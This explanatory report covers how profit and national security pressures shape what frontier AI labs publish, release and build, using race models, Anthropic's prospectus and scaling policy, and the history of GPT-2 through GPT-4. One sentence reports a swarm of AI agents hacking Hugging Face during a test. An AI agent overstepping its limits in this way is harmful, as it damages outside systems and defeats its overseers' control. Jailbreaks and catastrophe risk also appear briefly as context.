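# National security and commercial incentives in frontier AI: how they shape what labs publish and build

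## The two pressures and the decisions they act on

Frontier labs are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American examples, and DeepSeek is a Chinese one. Two pressures affect what these labs publish, release and build. The first is commercial. Training a leading model is expensive, and a lab recovers the money only if customers prefer its model to a competitor's. The second comes from claims about national security. Governments, and often the labs themselves, say that AI matters to military power, to cyberattack and cyberdefence, and to the balance of power between states.

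AI is a dual-use technology, which means that the same model can serve civilian ends and military or harmful ones. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares AI with nuclear energy, an older dual-use technology whose development the state led. The US government built the bomb in the Manhattan Project, and private firms could not run nuclear power plants until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. In AI, private companies lead while they are still discovering what the technology can do and what harm it can cause. Company executives therefore make choices that a cabinet might once have made, at least until a government steps in.

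### Four decisions

A lab decides whether to publish findings such as training methods, test results, and flaws in its own models. Outside researchers can check and build on published results, but competitors and foreign militaries can also read them.

A lab also decides what to do with a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), a paid connection over the internet that the developer can monitor and cut off. Anyone with enough technical skill can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, as CNAS points out, and the developer cannot recall or repair the copies.

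"Open" and "closed" are crude labels. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma split an AI system into eight components, including computing hardware, training data, source code, weights and the people who do the work, and argue that each can be open to a different degree. They criticize the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan for treating "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing. A company may release the weights but keep the data and code private.

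Labs also decide who may use a closed model, and they have many options between launching it publicly and keeping it internal. In a staged release, a lab makes a model available in steps, by size, capability or group of users, with checks between the steps. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, and labs now do something similar with their strongest cybersecurity tools, which go first to researchers and companies they have vetted. However, a customer with access to a model can copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs and doesn't require its weights.

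The decision about what to build is the hardest for outsiders to observe, because a model that nobody trained leaves nothing to inspect. Executives choose which abilities to train for, which customers to serve (enterprises, consumers, governments or the lab's own staff) and whether to delay training. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while demand for its products was growing, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

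### How a lab earns money, and why it expects a lead to pay

The best public evidence on a lab's finances is the prospectus that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed in October 2026 before offering shares to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Businesses pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes, while individuals can pay a fixed monthly subscription, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about $13.1 billion of the company's roughly $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers on usage-based fees. Many of those customers may cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has tried to keep them by offering enterprise contracts with cheaper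 tokens in return for a multi-year minimum spend that the customer cannot cancel.

Anthropic's spending commitments are far less flexible than its revenue. By 30 September 2026 it had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that pace. A company in this position cannot let its product fall behind, and Anthropic tells investors that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models.

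Sales figures support the claim. More than 80 percent of one recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The article also reports that open models processed over half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Buyers seem to send routine work to cheap models and pay heavily for the best one.

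The premium for being ahead is large but does not last. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open models trail closed ones by only about four months, and none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has held the top of the market for long. Anything that delays competitors, such as keeping a training method secret, lengthens the time a lab can charge that premium. The same secrecy also slows a rival state, which is much of why the labs' motives are hard to determine.

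Anthropic draws nearly all of its revenue from AI, but Google and Meta also have advertising businesses, which changes what they stand to lose by giving a model away.

### Three security interests under one name

People who invoke national security in arguments about AI may have any of three aims. The first is to prevent misuse by keeping a model's dangerous abilities from anyone, of any nationality, who would use them to attack computer networks or develop biological weapons. The second is to deny the technology to a rival state, which in American debate is chiefly China. This aim extends to harmless uses, since a rival can draw economic and military strength from them. The usual instrument is an export control, a legal limit on passing goods, technology or access to foreign countries or persons. The third aim is to supply their own state, so that its armed forces and intelligence agencies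 have the best models on terms they accept. A lab can serve the first two aims by holding back, but it can serve the third only by providing something to the state.

CNAS divides the interests differently, into limiting misuse, keeping AI systems reliable and controllable, and maintaining America's geopolitical advantage. The last includes both denial and supply, along with the hope that other countries will build on American technology. Reliability is a separate concern because a model that does not do what its users intend is dangerous even in friendly hands. CNAS also acknowledges that these interests can conflict. A government determined to stay ahead of China may set aside concerns about misuse, but it might lose its lead if it paused until it had resolved them.

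Denying customers access to AI for national security reasons can cost the seller revenue. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that future US limits on serving customers linked to China could narrow its market.

Security aims can conflict with each other, as an episode in June 2026 shows. Three days after Anthropic launched a model called Fable 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals to it and to a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not easily block only foreign nationals, so it cut off every customer, including Americans, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Companies that use such models to find and fix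 holes in their own software lose a defence against misuse when they lose access. RUSI adds that, in the longer term, allies who learn that Washington can switch off an American model overnight have a reason to turn to Chinese open-weight models, which would weaken the advantage that denying access is meant to protect. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in late June, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico.

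Security framing means presenting a decision about AI as a matter of national security, whether or not the claim is correct. Securitisation, a term from security studies, is the wider process by which an issue comes to be treated as an urgent threat that justifies exceptional measures outside ordinary politics. A company or a minister can attempt the framing alone, but securitisation requires others to accept it and leaves the decision to fewer people. RUSI cites the executive order that the White House issued shortly before Lutnick's letter as an example. The order invites labs to show certain models to the US government before anyone else, and a classified threshold determines which models qualify. Neither term implies that the threat is imaginary. RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention, but objects to a few people deciding questions of access on terms the public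 cannot see.

### Where the pressures agree and where they part

Profit and security can each favor or oppose release, which gives four combinations. "Release" here means any move towards openness, whether publishing a finding, giving out weights, admitting more users, or building a product at all.

| Profit favours | Security favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Withholding | A lab keeps the weights of its best model, so that neither competitors nor hostile states can run it. |
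| Release | Release | Meta gives away its Llama models and presents this as good for innovation and security and compatible with profit. |
| Release | Withholding | Customers linked to China would pay for Claude, and the US government may forbid Anthropic to serve them. |
| Withholding | Release | American open-weight models could draw users away from Chinese ones, but a lab that lives by metered access would be giving away what it sells. |

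The Llama case and the last row of the table both concern the release of weights, and security can favour release for much the same reason in both. The difference is the business model. A company's place in the table can also change. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open models in July 2024, but a year later, as Nobel and colleagues note, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

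The entry in the security column depends on which security interest one has in mind. CNAS wants the United States to foster its own open-weight models so as not to leave that market to Chinese firms. Someone who mainly fears misuse could object to releasing such models on the grounds that any skilled person can remove their safeguards.

Security can require a lab to share more than its weights. RUSI argues that as models grow more sophisticated, outside evaluators need deeper access to help find jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards). Yet labs hesitate to give that access to the European Union's AI Office because it is also their regulator.

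### Telling the motives apart

When a lab keeps its model weights closed and cites security as the reason, an observer can infer little about its motives. A lab that cared only about money would also keep its weights closed, and it would have good reason to cite security, which sounds better than profit.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts with even odds on whether profit or security drives a lab. She thinks a profit-driven lab would keep its weights closed 95% of the time, and a security-driven lab 99% of the time. Learning that the weights are closed moves her odds to only about 1.04 to 1 in favour of security. Now suppose she thinks a profit-driven lab would turn away a large customer on principle 10% of the time, and a security-driven lab 50% of the time. Starting again from even odds, a refusal moves her to 5 to 1 in favour of security.

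To tell the two motives apart, we can look for cases where they predict different behaviour. Many famous decisions are consistent with both. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, citing the software vulnerabilities it could find, some observers saw a publicity stunt. RUSI remarks that these companies have long combined sincere fear of catastrophe with talk of danger as a way to raise investors' expectations. Cooperation with the government is just as ambiguous, since trusted-partner status can bring contracts and keep competitors out.

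Anthropic rejected a condition that would have let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A lab that wanted only the next year's revenue would probably have accepted the condition. The dispute also set two security interests against each other, Anthropic's limits on misuse and the state's demand for access to its models.

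Even so, the refusal may have had a commercial motive. A company can give up revenue now to earn trust that benefits it later, from other customers or from engineers it hopes to hire. The cost was real enough that Anthropic warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But nobody outside the company knows what its managers expected to gain. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty allows directors to forgo profit, but it isn't evidence that they do.

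How much a lab will give up also matters. The delayed training run is some evidence of concern for safety, though we have only the company's word for it. Anthropic has declined to make the larger sacrifice of slowing development alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as a promise to admit outside evaluators whatever other labs do, but to slow development only if the whole industry does. We would expect this both from a lab that cares about safety but believes slowing down alone would achieve nothing and from a lab that doesn't want to lose sales, so this case does little to show which motive is at work.

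Governments deserve the same scrutiny. The Department of War cited national security to justify its designation of Anthropic. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August 2026, holding that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

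## How profit and rivalry set the speed of development

A lab that spends three extra months testing a model gives its competitors three months to catch up. How much this hurts the lab depends on how close the competitors are and how much it would lose if one of them got ahead. Two mathematical models, from 2013 and 2026, describe how careful and how fast labs would be under such pressure. Their numbers are illustrative, so the models can't be used to measure how dangerous the real race is, but they help show which conditions make a race worse.

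### Safety as the price of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

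A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capability, the leader has an advantage D and chooses a safety level s. The follower can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it, or win by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which is worth about s − D. The follower does better by cutting safety when s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore be as safe as D/e, up to the maximum of 1, without tempting the follower to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result for any number of teams, with D as the gap between the top two.

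With a lead of D = 0.2, the formula gives:

| Enmity e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff, standing back or cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |

The follower's two options are worth the same in each row because the leader has chosen the highest safety level that gives the follower no reason to cut safety. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 in the middle row, the follower would get 0.3 by standing back and almost 0.4 by cutting safety, so it would cut. The leader is equally far ahead in all three rows, and only the teams' dislike of losing changes. As that dislike grows, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 80 percent.

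Both commercial and security pressure can make an AI developer more averse to a rival winning the race. In a winner-take-all market, the company that comes second earns little, so it gains little from a competitor's success even if the product is safe. A government that sees another country as an enemy expects that country to use a safe, working AI against it. Treating AI development as a national security contest increases the aversion whether or not the threat is real, because developers act on what they believe would happen if they lost. An American lab that competes with a Chinese one may have both reasons to fear second place.

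More teams also make the race more dangerous, because the gap between the top two is usually smaller. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the formulas give a 67 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 83 percent with five. Halving e lowers the two-team figure to 42 percent.

Less obviously, information can raise the risk. The same two teams face a 67 percent chance of disaster if both know both teams' capabilities, compared with 50 percent if neither knows even its own. A leader that can see a competitor close behind cuts its precautions much further than one that can't. Published test scores might therefore make a race worse, although Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that would lower e.

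Much of this result depends on the assumption that each unit of caution lowers a team's score by one unit. When skill matters far more than cutting corners, the risk falls in every version of the model. The model also assumes that each team chooses how cautious to be only once, with its capability already fixed, whereas a real lab can respond to its competitors.

### A commercial prize and a shared danger

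*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast labs choose to develop AI. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each set aside a fixed 5 percent of their computing power for safety research and divide the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If they avoid one, a single lab wins a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning but does not guarantee it.

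Delay can reduce the danger because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime. A lab that goes a month faster gets its money a month sooner, which is worth 0.25 percent, and improves its odds of winning the prize, which is worth another 2.5 percent. It weighs these gains against the added danger, but it counts only the damage to its own stake, a third of the damage to the three labs together. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe. The lab therefore accepts a month of delay only if the delay lowers that sum by at least 0.083, about three times the 2.75 percent it would gain by going faster.

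If a common rule moved all three labs together, their odds of winning the prize would stay the same, and the decision to delay would take all of the damage into account. A month of delay would then be worthwhile for a gain of 0.25 percent, about one thirty-third of what racing labs require. In general, racing labs stop slowing down where the value of another month of delay equals Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ (kappa) is how strongly a head start improves the odds.

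| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
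| Three racing labs, κ halved | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |

The figures in the first row are inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and set κ so that labs in the model would choose that share. The model therefore can't show that real labs race this hard. In the model, impatience and indifference to other labs' losses explain only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3 percent, so if labs do go that fast, competition for the prize must account for the rest.

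The prize's share of the danger is less certain. In Gan's model, removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the damage from its own research, removing the contest closes only 39 percent. The average of the two is 65 percent, but it falls to 44 percent when he starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of only 5 to 10 percent, though for broader questions than his. The calibration fails below about 12 percent, because labs would spend more than half their computing power on research even without a prize.

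The case for delay depends on safety researchers learning over time. If they learned nothing, waiting would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous models, and even the common rule would not slow the labs. Spending more on safety doesn't end the race. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs respond by raising their capability research to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. He therefore expects the race to continue under the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but sets no speed limit.

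### Why more labs speed up the race and full openness slows it

Each new lab gives the others one more competitor to win the prize from, and every lab then takes a smaller share of the damage into account. In the main version of Gan's model, a new lab brings its own computing power but does not add to the industry's total danger at a given level of research. But if each new lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which range from one lab to five.

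If every lab immediately published all its findings about capability, all labs would work from one shared frontier. A lab that did more research would bring every lab's arrival forward equally, so it could not improve its odds of winning the prize. Its extra research would also change the shared danger and its own arrival date in the same proportion, so it would face the same trade-off between them as under a common rule. Total research would fall to the common-rule level of 0.06 percent. Removing only the contest for the prize, while the labs kept separate frontiers, would leave total research at 0.33 percent.

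This result holds only if labs publish all their research immediately. Gan notes that labs publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign competitors read what they publish. Any of these can restart the race or start a new one abroad.

Partial openness could be less safe than full openness or full secrecy. Labs that share enough to draw level with each other, but keep their last few steps private, have a D close to zero, which in the 2013 model means a safety level close to zero. The two models give different results for openness because a team in the earlier one can always pull ahead by cutting corners, while fully open labs in Gan's model cannot pull ahead at all. Knowing how capable competitors are is separate from having their findings, and theoretical results on its effects conflict. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder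 for two firms to sustain a slower pace, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance of capabilities safest.

### No single finish line

The AI market doesn't look like the race in either model, which ends when somebody wins. Labs sell new AI systems every few months, and customers can switch between them. A lab that falls behind in spring may lead by autumn, so it seems to have less reason to risk everything to be first.

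A modeler can reply that the advantage of finishing first is a matter of degree. In Gan's model, κ sets how much speed affects who wins the prize. At zero, speed has no effect, and at very large values the first lab to arrive almost certainly wins. At his fitted value, which lies between these extremes, a lab a year ahead of two level competitors wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. Even with κ halved, the labs finish in 29 months, compared with 69 under the common rule. The 2013 model can represent a similar range through its enmity parameter, e, which is low in a market that pays well for second place.

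The reply shows that labs may race without a winner-take-all prize. It doesn't establish how much a month's lead is worth, because Gan calculated that value from an assumed speed. Anthropic's sales suggest that being up to date pays, but a lab can earn that money without winning a lasting prize. Gan excludes customer revenue during the takeoff from the labs' payoffs, and he acknowledges that including it, or letting labs react to visible leads, could change their speed.

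### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment, regardless of what anyone else did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

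Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats.

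The new promises depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable, highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. It makes no promise to delay when a less careful competitor is close behind. This roughly fits D/e, in which caution grows with the lead. But in the formula safety falls to zero when the lead disappears, whereas Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever others do.

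Gan's model supports only part of Anthropic's reasoning, because restraint by one lab has a weak effect but still helps. If one of three labs cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the same limit would bring if it bound all three. Anthropic's claim that a lone pause could do harm depends on some labs being more careful than others, whereas the labs in Gan's model are identical.

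Competition was not the only reason for the change. In a post explaining the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that government action on AI safety had been slow, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organization, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible. Even a company with no competitors would face these testing and security problems. They are why a pause might last a long time, which would be so damaging because of competition.

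The policy's history also includes evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the 2023 version, and that its own safeguards against biological and chemical misuse came at a reasonable cost. Labs seem willing to copy each other's precautions when these are affordable. Neither race model can explain this, because neither includes customers or regulators who reward a lab for being careful. But a pause costs far more than a filter, and Anthropic's competitors had little reason to copy the policy's provision for pausing.

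### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, employees circulated a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom (Amodei, 2026). He said he had changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI developers, during a test.

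The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the three steps he proposed. Labs would first give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. A lab can admit evaluators on its own without giving up much, as Anthropic has promised to do, but in Gan's model a limit on speed requires everyone to take part.

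Amodei thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's model, a common rule with a delay of at most twelve months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent, which is a large improvement but leaves most of the danger in place.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and also promised to admit evaluators. But he had told employees he worried competitors would not want to coordinate, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*. Two companies can both prefer a joint slowdown but keep racing if neither trusts the other to stop.

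Elon Musk, who runs the competing lab xAI, also endorsed the call but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Holding capabilities back might protect the public from misuse, but it would not slow the race in Gan's model, where speed depends on research. It could even free computing power for more research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about models that can speed up AI research. Twelve cited competitive advantage as a reason for labs to keep such models to themselves, and ten cited scarce computing power. But ten thought labs' need for revenue and investment would push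 them to release the models.

American competition law complicates any agreement between labs. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists a joint pause among the ways labs could cooperate on safety, but warns that antitrust authorities may object when competitors agree to restrict output. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution could deter labs from cooperating. Amodei accepted that some forms of coordination would need government support, and later proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

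Critics questioned the motives behind the proposed limit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives make the race dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that binds everyone tends to preserve the current ranking, which benefits the leader, but a leader that sincerely feared a catastrophe would propose the same limit. Whether Amodei is willing to accept a law that someone else writes and enforces would be better evidence of his motives than the proposal itself.

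President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter post by the commentator Alberto. That belief implies an e close to 1. Amodei, however, wanted any slowdown to keep the United States ahead of China, and he backed restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and stronger protection against the theft and copying of American models.

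In the 2013 model's terms, Amodei was trying to make the American lead, D, large enough for American labs to be cautious. But the follower decides whether to overtake, so China's view of an American victory matters as much as Washington's view of a Chinese one. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. If restrictions on China doubled both the American lead and Chinese enmity, e, then D/e would stay the same, and American labs would have gained no room to be careful.

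## Why labs publish less of their research

In Gan's race model, labs that immediately published everything they learned would have little reason to hurry, because none of them could get ahead. Since 2019, however, the leading American labs have published less of their research. They first cited concerns about fake news, later added competition and, in late 2026, also cited concerns about the encryption that protects the internet.

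### GPT-2 and the fear of fake text

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders promised to encourage researchers to publish. But in January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote in an email that it would make sense to become less open as the organization came closer to building very powerful AI, and that sharing everything helped with recruitment in the meantime. OpenAI released the email in 2024 during a dispute with Elon Musk. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said publicly that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

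In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose trained values are called weights). It published a paper and a version less than a tenth of that size, but held back the full model. According to Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), the company feared that people would use it to mass-produce plausible text, such as fake product reviews and fake news. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using a term from computer security.

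OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the 6.72 they gave the version half its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone. The lack of observed misuse may mean that the danger was small, or that misuse went unnoticed because propaganda that passes for human writing is hard to spot.

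Critics of the delay in releasing GPT-2 borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish a software flaw after giving the maker time to fix it. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, and published its code, arguing that defenders needed to study the threat and that malicious actors could build such a model anyway. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first objected that models like GPT-2 weren't dangerous, but when his own team released a model, he argued that the danger was a reason for openness. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. They showed that a skilled team could get around the delay, though less capable people still had to wait for someone else to publish a copy.

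In March 2019, less than four weeks after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm, OpenAI LP, which could pay its first investors up to 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. The publicity about a model too dangerous to release probably helped OpenAI raise money. Despite the suspicious timing, OpenAI's initial decision to withhold the full model is better explained by a real worry about misuse, or a wish for attention, than by a plan to protect a future product. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, and it gave the full model away four months after Microsoft's investment, whereas a lab guarding a technical lead would probably have kept it.

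### GPT-3 and paid access

OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), its architecture, the mix of sources in its training data and the amount of text it had trained on. But OpenAI kept the weights private, and in June it began offering access through an API. In September Microsoft announced that it had obtained an exclusive license to the model itself.

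OpenAI said it offered GPT-3 through an API because revenue would help pay for its research and few outsiders could afford to run so large a model. It could also respond to misuse by changing or ending access, which it could not do once it had released the weights. All of this was true, but the incentives had changed since GPT-2. Withholding GPT-3's weights let OpenAI sell access to the model, while withholding GPT-2 had earned it nothing directly and lost it some goodwill.

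OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, but other labs with enough computing power could still rebuild the model from the published description. Meta trained a model of the same size, OPT-175B, and in May 2022 offered its weights to researchers on request.

### GPT-4 and the closing of the recipe

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023, OpenAI also stopped disclosing how it built its models. It withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used, the training method and how it assembled the data. It cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but did not say how much each mattered.

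Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told James Vincent of The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for publishing less, though he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly in earlier years. His ranking of competition above safety is unusually good evidence of motive, because a company that wanted to look public-spirited would have put safety first.

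GPT-4 did well on many professional exams, but outsiders could not independently check whether its training data included the exam questions, because OpenAI kept that data secret. OpenAI ran its own check and published the results. It also published a long account of the model's risks and the tests it had run before release. Disclosure was shifting from how a model works to how it behaves, but disclosure about behavior is also limited, since OpenAI now hides most of the reasoning text its newer models produce.

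Anthropic gave a different reason for secrecy the same month. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress across the field. It did publish safety research. If labs learn from one another's papers, withholding some could slow other labs, but it would also protect Anthropic's competitive position, so the policy is consistent with either a safety motive or a commercial one.

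### Google's tighter rules

Google saw a competitor benefit from its openness when OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers had published in 2017. In February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company would share papers only after it had turned the work into products, as Tiku and De Vynck (2023) reported in The Washington Post.

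Heikkilä and Morris (2025) reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging its two main AI research groups, then tightened its publication rules. Their account relies on seven unnamed current and former research scientists. Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the lab releasing the transformer paper under the new rules.

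DeepMind's reported reasons for withholding papers were largely commercial. One employee said the lab had blocked a paper showing that Google's Gemini was less capable or less safe than competitors' models, and another on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which it feared would look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that the lab blocks papers on security flaws and said it publishes them after giving the affected company time to respond. A six-month embargo makes commercial sense because new models go out of date within months. It does much less to protect the public from a dangerous method, which would still be dangerous when the embargo ended unless someone had used the time to prepare a defense.

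By January 2025, much of what the American labs knew about training a leading model had become a trade secret. DeepSeek published many of its training methods that month, which shows that labs can compete without keeping all their methods secret.

### What the measurements show

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known attempt to measure disclosure. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it reveals where its training data came from, how much computing power it used and how customers use its model.

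| Edition | Companies or groups | Average score | Range | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12–54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33–85 | Reports that developers prepared |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 40 | 14–95 | Developers' reports, or public documents where a company sent none |

The rise in 2024 occurred partly because the researchers asked developers for reports, and each developer disclosed previously unpublished facts on about 17 indicators. The results before and after the later fall are also not directly comparable, because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. Still, the companies remained most secretive about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release, which suggests that changes in measurement don't fully explain the overall decline.

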